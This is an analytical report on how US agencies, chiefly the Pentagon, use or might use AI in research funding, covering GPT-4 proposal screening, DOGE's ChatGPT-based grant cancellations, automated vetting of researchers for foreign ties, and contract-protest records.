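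The Pentagon had a good opportunity to use such tools in 2026, when Hegseth ordered a 90-day review of its nearly 90 laboratories and research centres. The reviewers collected more than 200 datasets, visited 30 sites and consulted an independent expert panel, according to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise*. Neither that account of the method nor a shorter one in Aerospace America mentions AI. The review did recommend AI for one administrative task, speeding up security clearances.

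AI could help to find related research that organisations label differently. The same field might be called "Human-Machine Teaming", "Autonomy and Teaming" or "AI Agent Development", depending on which organisation reported it, according to Military Times' *The Pentagon’s research infrastructure is ‘deteriorating,’ study finds* (2026). A keyword search for one of these names would miss the other two, while an embedding model would probably place all three close together. But the reviewers warned that titles do not show how deep or specific the work is, so the software would need full project descriptions.

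After publishing the review, the Pentagon announced new performance measures for the same institutions. In a press release republished by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, it promises separate measures for different kinds of institution, evidence that auditors can verify and a small pilot before wider use. Its description of the measures does not mention AI but does include a warning against relying on activity counts, which encourage organisations to report volume instead of results. The same objection applies to the Pentagon's published user counts for GenAI.mil.

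Even an accurate map of research would not determine what the armed services fund. In February 2026 GAO reported that the Pentagon's research office has limited power to make the services' research spending match the department's priorities.

### How people score small-business proposals

More is known about scoring, mainly because of the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, through which the Pentagon pays small companies to develop new technology. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) describes the process, largely from interviews with programme managers. Military and civilian employees suggest topics, and a technical specialist usually develops each one for a call for proposals. Reviewers then use quite different methods to judge the proposals on technical merit, the team's qualifications and commercial potential.

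| Organisation | Who reviews a proposal | How they reach a result |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | At least three reviewers | They add up their scores |
| Navy | At least two, preferably three | They agree as a panel, without scores |
| Army | At least three, preferably five | A panel discusses the scores |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Usually only the person who wrote the topic | A standard scoring sheet |
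| DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | A programme manager, with advice from colleagues | A recommendation that a deputy director must support |

Army panels also consider scores from evaluation software called Valid Eval. Nothing in the National Academies' description suggests that an LLM reads the proposals.

Some offices have too few reviewers. In 2022 Congress told agencies to hold at least one "open topic" competition a year, in which companies propose their own ideas. Smaller offices told the National Academies that they received more proposals than they could evaluate. If an LLM could reliably remove the weakest quarter of the proposals, it would save these offices a lot of reading.

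### GPT-4 as a reviewer

Major Cullen Tores of the US Marine Corps tested that idea in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Evaluating SBIR Proposals* (2024). Tores had OpenAI's GPT-4 score 133 proposals that companies had sent to Marine Corps Systems Command in response to calls from 2017 and 2018. Teams of human reviewers had already agreed on a score for each, with up to 40 points for technical merit, 30 for the team and 30 for commercial potential.

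Tores was paying for the experiment himself, so to save money a program removed common words from each proposal. Lists of common words often include "not", so this step may have deleted some negations. The program then sent the text to GPT-4 with the topic's requirements and one of three prompts. In the plain prompt, Tores set out the criteria and explained that only one or two proposals would win. In the question prompt, he told GPT-4 to ask detailed questions about the proposal before scoring it. In the evaluator prompt, he told it to act as an experienced SBIR evaluator and reason step by step.

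GPT-4 returned incomplete evaluations for 16 proposals with the question prompt and for one with the plain prompt. It also varied the format of its scores despite explicit instructions, so Tores had to collect some of them by hand.

The human scores were widely spread, while GPT-4's bunched together. Its most common scores were 35 out of 40 for technical merit and 25 out of 30 for each of the other criteria. To spread the scores out, Tores told GPT-4 that only exceptional proposals could score that high, but the distribution barely changed. Bunching is a serious fault when ranking proposals, because tiny differences then decide the order.

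GPT-4's scores explained between 0.5 and 7.8 per cent of the variation in the human scores, depending on the prompt and the criterion. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.07 and 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of the gap may reflect differences in how strictly the human teams marked, rather than how well GPT-4 read the proposals. The ten topics had different teams, and GPT-4 could not have detected such differences from the text.

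Tores then asked whether GPT-4 could at least identify weak proposals. He set a cut-off at the average bottom-quarter score, separately for the human scores and GPT-4's, and called everything below it noncompetitive. The plain prompt gave this result for 132 proposals:

| | GPT-4 would reject | GPT-4 would keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompetitive, by human score | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| Competitive, by human score | 19 | 79 | 98 |

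This kind of table is called a confusion matrix. GPT-4's classification matched the human one on 94 of the 132 proposals, or 71 per cent. Across the three prompts, agreement ranged from 68 to 72 per cent, and GPT-4 rejected 19 or 20 competitive proposals each time. Labelling every proposal competitive would have produced 74 or 75 per cent agreement.

That comparison is a little unfair, because a program that never rejects anything saves no work. GPT-4 rejected 34 proposals, 15 of which were noncompetitive, while rejecting 34 at random would have caught about nine. But the human reviewers had rated more than half of the proposals GPT-4 rejected as competitive.

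An office could also choose a different cut-off. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of weak proposals rejected against the share of good ones rejected for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen weak proposal gets a lower score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The three prompts had areas in the low to mid 0.60s, with no statistically significant differences between them.

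With the plain prompt and a cautious cut-off, the model screened out about 30 per cent of the weak proposals and 10 per cent of the good ones, or roughly ten of each. With the evaluator prompt and a looser cut-off, it screened out about 70 per cent of the weak proposals and 30 per cent of the good ones, or about 24 weak and 29 good. Neither result would appeal to an office that wants to find the best one or two proposals on each topic.

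Tores also estimated the cost of using GPT-4 to filter proposals. An office that spends $600,000 a year evaluating 1,000 proposals would save $150,000 if the filter removed a quarter of them. Tores valued each competitive proposal at $5,000, based on a 5 per cent chance of a $100,000 award. He calculated that the filter would wrongly reject 38 competitive proposals, a loss of $190,000, which would leave the office $40,000 worse off.

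The estimate of 38 wrongly rejected proposals is too low. GPT-4 wrongly rejected 15 per cent of all the proposals, but Tores applied that percentage only to the 250 that the software would remove. In the confusion matrix, 19 of the 34 rejected proposals were competitive. At that rate, the software would wrongly reject about 140 of the 250, and the net loss would be around $550,000. However, $5,000 is probably too high an estimate of the cost of each mistake, because the office would still give the award to another company. The actual loss is the difference in quality between the two projects, which nobody has measured. Tores also does not say whether GPT-4 would have rejected any of the eventual winners, which an office would most want to know.

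Tores concluded that the method was promising but not reliable enough to use. That was a fair judgement of GPT-4 in 2024, but much stronger models have since replaced it, so the study is now more useful as a design to repeat than as evidence about current tools.

### Disagreement with reviewers is not always error

Tores had to treat the human scores as correct to calculate these results, but he gives several reasons to doubt them. Reviewers vary in expertise, work under time pressure, and may quickly give a low score to a proposal that looks weak so they can move on. They also do not label proposals as noncompetitive in practice; Tores created that category. When GPT-4 and the reviewers disagreed, either may have been wrong, as in Keith's test on the aims of past wars.

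Research on human reviewers supports these doubts. *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) found essentially no agreement among 43 reviewers about the quality of 25 applications. The applications had all eventually won funding, so they probably differed less in quality than a normal batch would. The finding still matters because funders have the most trouble choosing between good proposals.

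In a larger experiment in 2021, two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, separately judged the same 882 papers and disagreed about whether to accept 23 per cent of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In Tores's study, GPT-4 and the human reviewers disagreed on 29 per cent of proposals with the plain prompt, compared with about 38 per cent expected from random choices. The tasks differ, since a conference picks the best quarter of papers and Tores was looking for the worst quarter of proposals, but the comparison suggests that 100 per cent agreement is the wrong target. Tores's study, like Keith's, had no second human team for comparison.

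Results would be a better standard than opinions, but they exist only for funded projects. An office could check whether high-scoring winners produced useful technology, but it could not check the rejected proposals unless it deliberately funded some low-scoring ones. An LLM tested on old proposals might also have learned from its training data which companies succeeded. The version of GPT-4 that Tores used had training data up to April 2023, about five years after the proposals.

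Later studies of LLMs as reviewers give mixed results. Mike Thelwall (2025), in *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to score 51 papers 30 times each and averaged the results. The averages correlated at 0.67 with human scores, much higher than Tores found. Averaging reduces the random variation in single scores, and Tores used only one score per proposal and prompt. Thelwall got the best results when ChatGPT saw only the title and abstract. This is slightly worrying because it suggests the score depends more on how authors describe their work than on the details of what they did.

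LLMs can also be biased in ways that a correlation with human scores does not show. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues had an LLM evaluate economics papers while they varied the names and institutions on them. The LLM could distinguish stronger papers from weaker ones, but it favoured prominent institutions, men and famous economists. Human reviewers often have similar preferences, so an LLM could agree closely with them partly because it shares their bias. Removing names would help with papers, but it is harder with SBIR proposals because reviewers have to assess the team's qualifications.

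The wording of the prompt can also affect an LLM's results. Tores cites a Google test in which an LLM scored 71.8 per cent on school mathematics when told to think step by step, 60.5 per cent when told to solve the problem together, and 49.4 per cent when the prompt combined the two ideas. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but an office that changes its prompt halfway through a competition could still treat early and late applicants differently. Applicants may also learn to write what the model favours, which could raise their scores without improving their research.

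LLMs may be more useful for helping reviewers than for replacing them. At ICLR, another AI conference, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised study in which an LLM commented on reviews that people had already written, for instance by pointing out vague criticisms. About 27 per cent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. The reviewers made their own judgements before seeing the LLM's comments, as research on automation bias recommends, and researchers who submitted papers could still challenge the stated reasons. The study does not show that the conference chose better papers.

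### What civilian funders allow

Civilian agencies began by restricting AI in peer review, mainly to protect confidentiality. In June 2023 the NIH banned reviewers from putting any part of an application or critique into online generative AI tools, because it could not guarantee what would happen to the text. *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy's science office adopted similar rules in late 2025; the publisher sells AI software for writing grant applications. Since September 2025 the NIH has also refused to consider applications that AI substantially wrote, and it accepts no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher.

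In May 2026, ARPA-H, a health research agency modelled on DARPA, announced a programme called IGoR, which will pay about three teams to develop AI for medical research. Applicants first send an outline of five to ten pages. The agency said that secure LLM tools would "organize, summarize, and surface key information" from these outlines, while human experts would remain responsible for all evaluation and decisions.

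Griffin goes too far in arguing that the pilot has ended the general ban on AI in federal peer review. The NIH forbids individual reviewers to paste confidential text into outside services, and a system that an agency controls does not raise the same problem. Tores relied on a similar distinction when he used a version of OpenAI's service whose terms excluded customers' data from training. The NIH's own fingerprinting software has also processed applications since 2009.

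A summary can be inaccurate even when a secure system protects the applicant's ideas. If it omits the main innovation, ARPA-H's experts could give the full outline less attention than it deserves, and the applicant would probably never find out. ARPA-H could measure this risk fairly easily by having some experts work from the outlines alone and comparing their choices with those of experts who also read the summaries.

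### The humanities grants

The best-documented case of American officials using an LLM to judge grants comes from outside the military and involved cancelling them. In April 2025 the Trump administration ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Scholarly societies and authors sued. In May 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled against the government in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), which described this as the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history.

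Two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting group, directed the cuts to humanities grants. They asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The prompt required a yes or no and a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. Even a very slight connection to DEI would count as "relate at all", and 120 characters is only about 20 words.

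One of the two testified that he had not defined "DEI" in the prompt and did not know how ChatGPT understood it, the Miami Herald reported. ChatGPT's answers went into a spreadsheet alongside recommendations from the agency's staff. DOGE's staff acknowledged that they had flagged grants without examining the applications themselves, according to CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"*. One of the projects labelled DEI was an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

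DOGE also cut grants that it thought added to the national debt, so ChatGPT did not choose all 1,400. The government's lawyers described ChatGPT's role as smaller still. Their brief, quoted in the opinion and then by the SDNY Blog, said that the DOGE employee had used it only to look at grant descriptions and "inform DEI rationale".

The lawyers also argued that the government had not violated the Constitution because any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" (quoted in WTOP News, *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026). On this reasoning, officials who adopt an LLM's classification are as responsible for it as if they had made it themselves.

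McMahon found that the cuts violated the First Amendment and the equal protection guarantee of the Fifth, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Those objections would apply equally to a list compiled by hand, and the ruling does not forbid agencies to use LLMs on grants. The case also gives no error rate for ChatGPT, because nobody had defined DEI and there was no agreed answer to compare its answers with.

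The grantees learned how DOGE had made its choices only because they sued. Their termination letters carried the signature of the agency's acting chairman, but DOGE had added it. The details, including the exact wording of the prompt, came from sworn testimony and documents that the government had to hand over. The Army used CamoGPT for a similar task, searching for diversity material, but the public has not seen its prompts.

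## AI screening of funded researchers for foreign ties

Before the Pentagon funds a research proposal that its scientific reviewers favor, its staff check the researchers' foreign jobs, funding and partners for ties that could let another government influence the work or obtain it improperly. Anyone can read the published results of fundamental research, so the concern is mainly about unpublished data, patents and undisclosed obligations. The Pentagon wants software to do part of this checking because it has far more awards than its staff can examine.

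### Two people for 27,000 awards

The DoD Office of Inspector General issued its classified *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* in May 2025. Defense News later obtained a declassified copy through a records request, and Military Times published the main findings. The Pentagon had two people to oversee more than 27,000 academic research awards and had not asked for more staff.

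About 80 per cent of the Air Force funding transactions that the inspector general sampled lacked documents that can reveal a scientist's foreign funding, outside employers and other possible conflicts. The Air Force and DARPA told the evaluators that they had skipped a required annual check to confirm that researchers named in progress reports do not belong to banned foreign recruitment programmes.

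An office may have failed to request or file the missing documents, so their absence does not show that any researcher hid anything. Software cannot analyse forms that nobody collected, but it can list every award with a missing form. Compiling this list does not require AI or involve accusing anyone.

More staff could also have done some of the work. Spending one hour a year on each award would take 27,000 hours, the work of about 15 full-time employees. An hour is enough to check whether the forms are complete and compare them with published lists, but not to read a scientist's papers in Chinese or trace a company's owners.

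### The January 2026 memo and what followed

When reporters asked about extra staff, a Pentagon official pointed to a memo Emil Michael issued on 7 January 2026. In it, Michael told the CDAO (now the Super Intelligence Office) to identify tools for automated vetting of researchers before an award and for continuous monitoring, which repeats the check during the project. He also ordered a shared repository of risk reviews, which would let the Navy see what the Army had already found about the same researcher.

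In its public announcement, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, the Department of War promises automated tools only "where practicable" and names no product, supplier or completion date. According to AIP's science policy newsletter *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026), the memo requires staff to carry out yearly spot checks on all awards that have security conditions and at least 25 per cent of the rest. With 27,000 awards, that is at least 6,750 checks a year. If the same two people did them all, each would have to finish about 15 every working day.

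The best-documented results so far are new rules and a round of audits rather than software. The Pentagon told Military Times that it "leverages advanced analytical tools to augment human expertise" but did not name the tools. Some may predate the memo, since GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2024) had already found agencies acquiring more tools to vet companies applying for research money.

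People at universities carried out the audits. Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026) reports that on 17 August 2026 the Pentagon gave 30 universities two weeks to review their foreign partnerships or risk losing future funding. The universities had to look for ties to 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran on the Pentagon's "1286 list", named after a section of a 2018 law, and to organisations linked with rebranded Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture. In October the Pentagon announced that all 30 had finished and taken more than 80 "termination-related actions". The press release, republished by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, does not mention automated vetting.

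### A review, step by step

Staff who review fundamental research use a decision matrix, which lists warning signs and what to do about each. The Department of War (2026) updated the matrix to follow Michael's memo. Staff apply it to the key people on proposals already selected for a possible award. They look at four factors: foreign recruitment programmes, funding, patents, and ties to organisations on any of 13 government lists. For each factor, they decide whether to rule out funding, require measures to reduce the risk, or take no action.

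| Step | What software can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collect disclosures | List missing or incomplete forms | Whether an omission was a mistake or an attempt to hide something |
| Check the 13 lists | Match the names of employers, funders and partners | Whether a similar name belongs to the same organisation |
| Review recent papers | Find co-authors and their employers | Whether the authors worked together directly, and on what |
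| Trace funding | Find sponsors named in papers | Whether the money went to this researcher or to a co-author |
| Check patents | Compare filing dates and countries | Whether US-funded research led to the invention |
| Look for recruitment programmes | Find mentions in CVs and on websites | Whether the programme counts as "malign" and the researcher is still in it |
| Decide what to do | Put the evidence in one place | Whether the risk is acceptable, and how to reduce it |

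Suppose that in November 2026 staff review an engineer at an American university. The engineer wrote a paper in 2023 with a scientist at a Chinese university that the Pentagon added to the 1286 list in July 2026. The engineer also held an unpaid visiting post there until 2020, and the Chinese university's website still lists the post.

Software can find the paper and the list entry in seconds. Most of the matrix covers the previous five years, but it uses the lists in force on the day of the review. The paper therefore counts against the engineer even though the university was not on the list when the two scientists wrote the paper. This will happen more often as the list grows. The July update added prominent civilian universities, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026).

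The matrix calls for measures to reduce the risk from the joint paper, but the paper alone cannot justify refusing the funding. The visiting post ended too long ago to count under the matrix. Software that relied on the website would treat the post as current, and a person would have to find out when it ended, perhaps by asking the engineer.

A screening program could also mistake a degree for an affiliation. The matrix counts visiting, honorary and unpaid posts as affiliations, but not time spent as a student. A program that searched CVs for the names of listed universities would flag everyone who had studied at one.

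The hardest step is deciding whether a recruitment programme is malign. Under the law, a programme is malign only if it provides a benefit, such as money or a title, in exchange for at least one of nine things, which include handing over unpublished data without permission and having to hide the arrangement from the US funder. The sponsor must also have a link to a country of concern or appear on a Pentagon list. An LLM could find and translate the relevant clauses if it had the contract, but the only public evidence is usually a line on a CV or an acknowledgement in a paper, which does not show what the researcher agreed to.

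If the first check finds a possible problem, grant staff in the relevant part of the Pentagon review the proposal again, according to GAO's *Research Security* (2026). They decide case by case what measures to take. At other agencies, measures range from additional training to removing a researcher from the project.

### Mistakes in an AI-aided report

Congress identified some of the cases the Pentagon is now examining. In September 2025 the Republican-led House Select Committee on China reported that about 1,400 Pentagon-funded papers published over two years involved Chinese partners. More than 700 of them involved organisations tied to China's defence research and industry, according to the committee's *ICYMI* (2026). The committee used AI tools to find some of the cases. In his memo, Michael orders a damage assessment of a selection of them.

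Military Times described two errors in the committee's report. The committee named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, an essay with no American authors or federal funding. The committee also listed a paper on single-electron transistors, by an author linked to the Chinese military, as Pentagon-funded, but the paper had only referred to other work that the Pentagon paid for.

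In both cases the names were in the documents, but the committee got the relation between them wrong. Matching names cannot prevent this kind of error, because a sponsor's name can appear in a paper for many reasons. Two mistakes do not give an error rate for 1,400 papers, and it is unclear whether software or a member of staff made them. The committee declined to comment.

Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities (AAU) pointed out that the same mistakes had been made under the China Initiative, in which the first Trump administration prosecuted dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and then dropped nearly all the charges. About 30 per cent of the programme's 77 cases involved academics accused of not disclosing Chinese partners or funding. Often the rules had not required disclosure, or the partner or money did not exist. Smith said investigators had treated co-authorship as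 direct contact and old ties as current ones, and that AI trained on publication records could reproduce those assumptions.

The parallel fits software that scores people on co-authors and affiliations well, but it is weaker for the matrix, which limits the use of co-authorship. Whether the software follows those limits depends on how its developers turn the matrix into rules, and outsiders have not seen that process.

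Some researchers did conceal foreign ties. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to Pentagon investigators about taking part in a Chinese recruitment programme. Lieber was born in the United States, so a search for foreign-born scientists would have missed him.

### The case for automation

David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that screens people for US security clearances, argues that the Pentagon cannot keep up without software because there are too many scientists and institutions, and staff receive a large volume of alerts, many of them duplicates. He wants software to direct analysts to the important alerts and leave people to judge context and intent.

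Jeffrey Stoff, a Chinese-language linguist who spent 18 years as an intelligence analyst, would give software a smaller role. Stoff recommends using AI for laborious work, such as comparing financial disclosures with lists of banned organisations, and having people check the results. Stoff also thinks the Pentagon needs more staff who know the language, the culture and the detailed rules, because some improper ties don't appear in any data that software can read.

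Universities reported receiving $27.6 million from organisations on government watch lists in roughly the second half of 2025, according to CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities*. Officials and independent analysts said that nobody had been comparing the donors with the lists. Not all of this money was improper, because a watch list may call only for extra caution, but a simple program could have found the matches years earlier.

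Graham (2026) reported in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* that the US Department of Transportation has described a more ambitious tool. Neil Chaudhry, the department's senior adviser on AI, said in October that the tool investigates lead researchers once their proposals reach the final selection. According to The Vanguard USA, it searches for links to Chinese Communist Party leaders and Russian oligarchs, including links through chains of investors. Chaudhry gave the example of a start-up with money from a Silicon Valley fund, which is itself financed by a Malaysian fund owned by a Chinese bank.

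Tracing such a chain by hand is slow, so the tool could save a lot of time. But if each of three links is right 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain is right only about 73 per cent of the time. Chaudhry said the tool checks for questionable funding, not skin colour or nationality, but did not name the model or say how many researchers it had checked. The tool is also missing from the department's latest public inventory of its AI uses, so a rejected applicant would have had no reason to ask about it before Chaudhry's speech.

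### How many flags would be false

Even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of the Pentagon's 27,000 awards, or 135, have a real problem, and that the software is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not an award has a problem. It would flag 128 of the 135 and miss seven. It would also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other 26,865 awards, or 1,343, so only about 9 per cent of its flags would be correct.

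The table shows how this changes with other assumptions, all equally hypothetical.

| Awards with a real problem | Software is right | Real cases flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 128 | 1,343 | 9% |
| 2% | 95% | 513 | 1,323 | 28% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 134 | 269 | 33% |

A tool with these results could still be very useful. In the first row, it cuts the number of files that people must read closely from 27,000 to 1,471. Reading them at four hours each would take a little over three full-time employees, which the Pentagon could easily afford. If the Pentagon kept only two overseers and nobody else investigated the flags, many flags would get a hurried look or none. A busy official might then treat a flag as a confirmed finding. Another might dismiss a flag because the previous ten were false.

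If staff record a mistaken flag in the shared repository without noting that it was false, it could count against the researcher in every later application. Recording that it was false, and why, would save colleagues elsewhere in the Pentagon from repeating the investigation.

Real screening produces flags at a similar rate, though by different methods. According to GAO's *Small Business Research Programs*, published in November 2026, the Air Force and four civilian agencies checked more than 28,000 small-business proposals in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 and identified over 1,700 possible foreign risks, or about six for every 100 proposals. One involved a researcher who was also a professor in China, and another involved a company that had not disclosed a foreign business. GAO counted possible risks, not confirmed cases, so the total does not show how many flags were false.

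The Pentagon could measure the accuracy of its software with the spot checks it has already ordered. If staff chose the 25 per cent of awards at random and examined them without seeing the software's result, they could count both the problems it missed and its false alarms. They would first have to agree on what counts as a real problem, because experts may disagree about whether a tie is improper even when the facts, such as where a co-author works, are easy to establish.

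### Safeguards against discrimination

US law forbids agencies to carry out these reviews in a way that targets or discriminates against people because of race, ethnicity or national origin. In its January 2026 report, GAO examined whether the Pentagon and four civilian agencies had five safeguards that could help to prevent this. GAO rated the Pentagon as follows:

| Safeguard | Pentagon |
|---|---|
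| More than one level of review | Fully adopted |
| Openness about the process | Partly adopted |
| Training staff in non-discrimination | Partly adopted |
| Using demographic data to check results | Not adopted |
| Public commitment by leaders | Not adopted |

None of the five agencies had assessed whether its safeguards worked. GAO recommended that all of them do so. The Pentagon did not comment.

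Only the NIH had usable data on race. Between 2017 and 2024 it received allegations of improper foreign influence involving 657 scientists, and for 570 of them the allegations concerned China. Most of the cases it reviewed involved researchers who identified as Asian. GAO found no statistically significant difference between racial groups in the share of cases that ended in a serious violation.

That result is mildly reassuring. If the NIH had been accusing Asian researchers on weaker evidence, a smaller share of their cases should have ended in findings of serious violations. But the NIH also decided the outcomes, so biased decisions could hide bias in whom it suspected. Innocent researchers also have to go through an investigation before their cases are closed.

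The Pentagon cannot run even this test because it does not collect the necessary data, and it told GAO that it has no plans to. Officials cited a lack of staff and researchers' fear that the government would misuse the information. That fear is reasonable, but without the data nobody can tell whether new screening software flags one group more often for no good reason.

Screening software could flag scientists of Chinese descent more often than others without using race as an input. Most institutions on the 1286 list are Chinese, so scientists who have worked in China are more likely to have a listed co-author. Many different Chinese names also look identical in Latin letters, which makes it easier to confuse two scientists. Gisela Perez Kusakawa of the Asian American Scholar Forum complained that the Pentagon had not explained what data the new tools would use or asked the affected researchers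 for their views.

### What a flagged researcher can learn or contest

The Pentagon told Military Times that it does not disclose the criteria and weighting behind its threat assessments, whether people or software make them. It has published the matrix, so researchers can find out which ties matter, but not how software came to flag such a tie or how much the tie counted.

The formal right of appeal belongs mainly to the university, because it is the applicant. It can appeal a decision to Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who ordered the stricter screening. GAO heard that universities may put their relations with a funder ahead of defending one scientist, and that scientists often get too little information to answer an accusation. GAO recommended in 2020 that the Pentagon establish a written process for handling failures to disclose, but as of August 2025 the Pentagon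 had not finalized one.

Congress has given individuals one protection. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon must notify anyone it suspects of knowingly engaging with an organisation on the 1286 list and have an appeals procedure, according to AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats* (2026). As AAU describes it, this protection does not extend to someone whose application fails because of an unexplained flag, or whose name the software has mistaken for another person's.

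Companies that bid for contracts can get more information, but usually late. The Air Force refused a contract to Kayhan Space, a Colorado software company, because of its founders' past ties to Iran. Both founders are American citizens who had emigrated about 20 years earlier. They had studied at a Tehran university that the Air Force linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and one had worked for a subsidiary of a bank now under sanctions. In 2026 the Court of Federal Claims upheld the decision and found that the company had no right to respond before the Air Force decided, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Concerns Can Bar SBIR Awards* (2026). Kayhan received a detailed explanation only after protesting to GAO, which grant applicants cannot do.

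The National Law Review does not report any use of AI in the Kayhan case, but a screening tool's result in such a case would depend on which rules it applied. Ties that old would need no action under the matrix for fundamental research, while the rules for small businesses have no time limit.

A scientist may also lose a foreign partner without any government decision to appeal. The terminations that followed the August audits included "precautionary" ones involving organisations not on the 1286 list. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026) noted that news reports did not give the number of these. A university with two weeks to report and its federal funding at risk has good reason to end a harmless partnership instead of defending it.

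To contest a mistaken match, a researcher mostly needs to see the document, name, date and list entry behind it. When the source is public, the Pentagon could provide these details without revealing how its software weighs evidence. The engineer with the outdated web page could then settle the matter with a letter showing when the post ended.

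## Court and protest records on AI in contract awards

A company that loses a military contract can force the agency to produce its evaluation of the bids, so contract disputes have revealed details about officials' use of AI that rarely emerge from grant decisions. When a losing bidder protests to GAO, the agency must respond with a report and the relevant documents. Under a protective order, the bidder's lawyers can usually read the evaluation of the winning bid, but they may not show it to their client. The bidder can also sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which requires the agency to file its administrative record.

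Neither GAO nor the court decides which bid was best. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in these cases, said in *Anders Construction, Inc. v. US* (2026) that judges can overturn a contracting decision only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. They must also judge the decision by the reasons in the record. In *Govcio, LLC v. United States* (on the website Counsel Stack), the Internal Revenue Service had cited an executive order to justify a contract without competition. The judge found nothing in the record that explained why the order made the contract urgent.

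The agency compiles the record, so it has some control over what a protester can learn. Judges do not readily let protesters look further. According to the law firm Pillsbury's *Agency Can Take Offeror at Its Word*, a judge in November 2025 refused a company's request for discovery, in which one side can demand documents and question witnesses. In a case summarised by PubKGroup, a judge refused to add evaluation records from a parallel competition. A bidder who wants to see an AI tool's output therefore has to show that the output was part of the disputed decision.

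Rejected grant applicants have weaker options than losing contract bidders because they cannot protest to GAO. They can ask the agency for comments or reconsideration and request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act lets agencies withhold drafts and internal advice. Few would pay for a lawsuit over one research grant, and the suit that exposed ChatGPT's role in the humanities grant cuts concerned a mass cancellation.

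Whether an applicant can challenge an award decision in court depends more on the award's legal form than on its purpose. In July 2026 the Court of Federal Claims ruled that it could hear a company's complaint about not receiving a follow-on award in the SBIR programme for small businesses (Bradel, 2026, *Court of Federal Claims determines that it has bid protest jurisdiction*). In October it let two companies challenge their elimination from a Navy competition for prototype uncrewed ships (Lotshaw, 2026, *Judge Sinks Feds' Bid To Duck Prototype Competition Protest*). A start-up with a research contract may therefore have a way to see its evaluation that a university laboratory seeking a grant for similar work does not.

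### The White Sands award

The most informative case so far is *TRAX International Corp. v. United States*, which concerns support services at White Sands Missile Range, a Pentagon test site in New Mexico. The Army asked for bids in May 2025 and received three. It chose Southwest Range Services, which already held the contract, over TRAX, which does similar work at another Army range.

In a source selection of this kind, an evaluation board lists the strengths and weaknesses of each proposal and rates it. A single official, the source selection authority, then compares the proposals and picks the winner. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) gives the results for the two companies:

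| Factor | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding: 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | Outstanding: 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | Good: 2 strengths, 1 weakness | Outstanding: 3 significant strengths |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
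| Evaluated price | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |

The selecting official decided that Southwest Range's technical advantages justified paying $29.4 million more. Under the Army's published criteria, the non-price factors combined were significantly more important than price.

TRAX protested to GAO, challenging, among other things, the one weakness the board had assigned to its proposal. The board had assigned it because TRAX supposedly planned to reassign existing staff by mirroring the range's organisational structure. TRAX replied that its proposal mentioned "mirroring" only once, in a different section, and that its plan for existing staff described no such approach. The Army conceded that it had "errantly assigned" the weakness but called the error harmless.

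GAO agreed and denied the protest on 14 May 2026. A protester has to show that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the error. The selecting official had listed the weakness but did not mention it when explaining why Southwest Range's proposal was better. The weakness also fell under continuity of operations, the less important of the two technical subfactors.

GAO's reasoning about that one weakness is persuasive. Without it, Southwest Range would still have had five significant strengths to TRAX's one. But this comparison assumes that the board's lists of strengths were sound, and TRAX disputed them too.

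GAO checked some of them against the proposals. TRAX argued, for example, that the board had credited Southwest Range with promising to keep 100 per cent of the existing workforce when it had promised only 97 per cent. GAO found that 97 per cent was the company's retention rate at the start of its previous contract, in December 2019, and that it had proposed to keep everyone this time. An LLM could easily have confused the two figures, but the board's finding was right. This kind of check works whether a person or a machine wrote the finding. It is less useful for spotting strengths in TRAX's proposal that the board overlooked.

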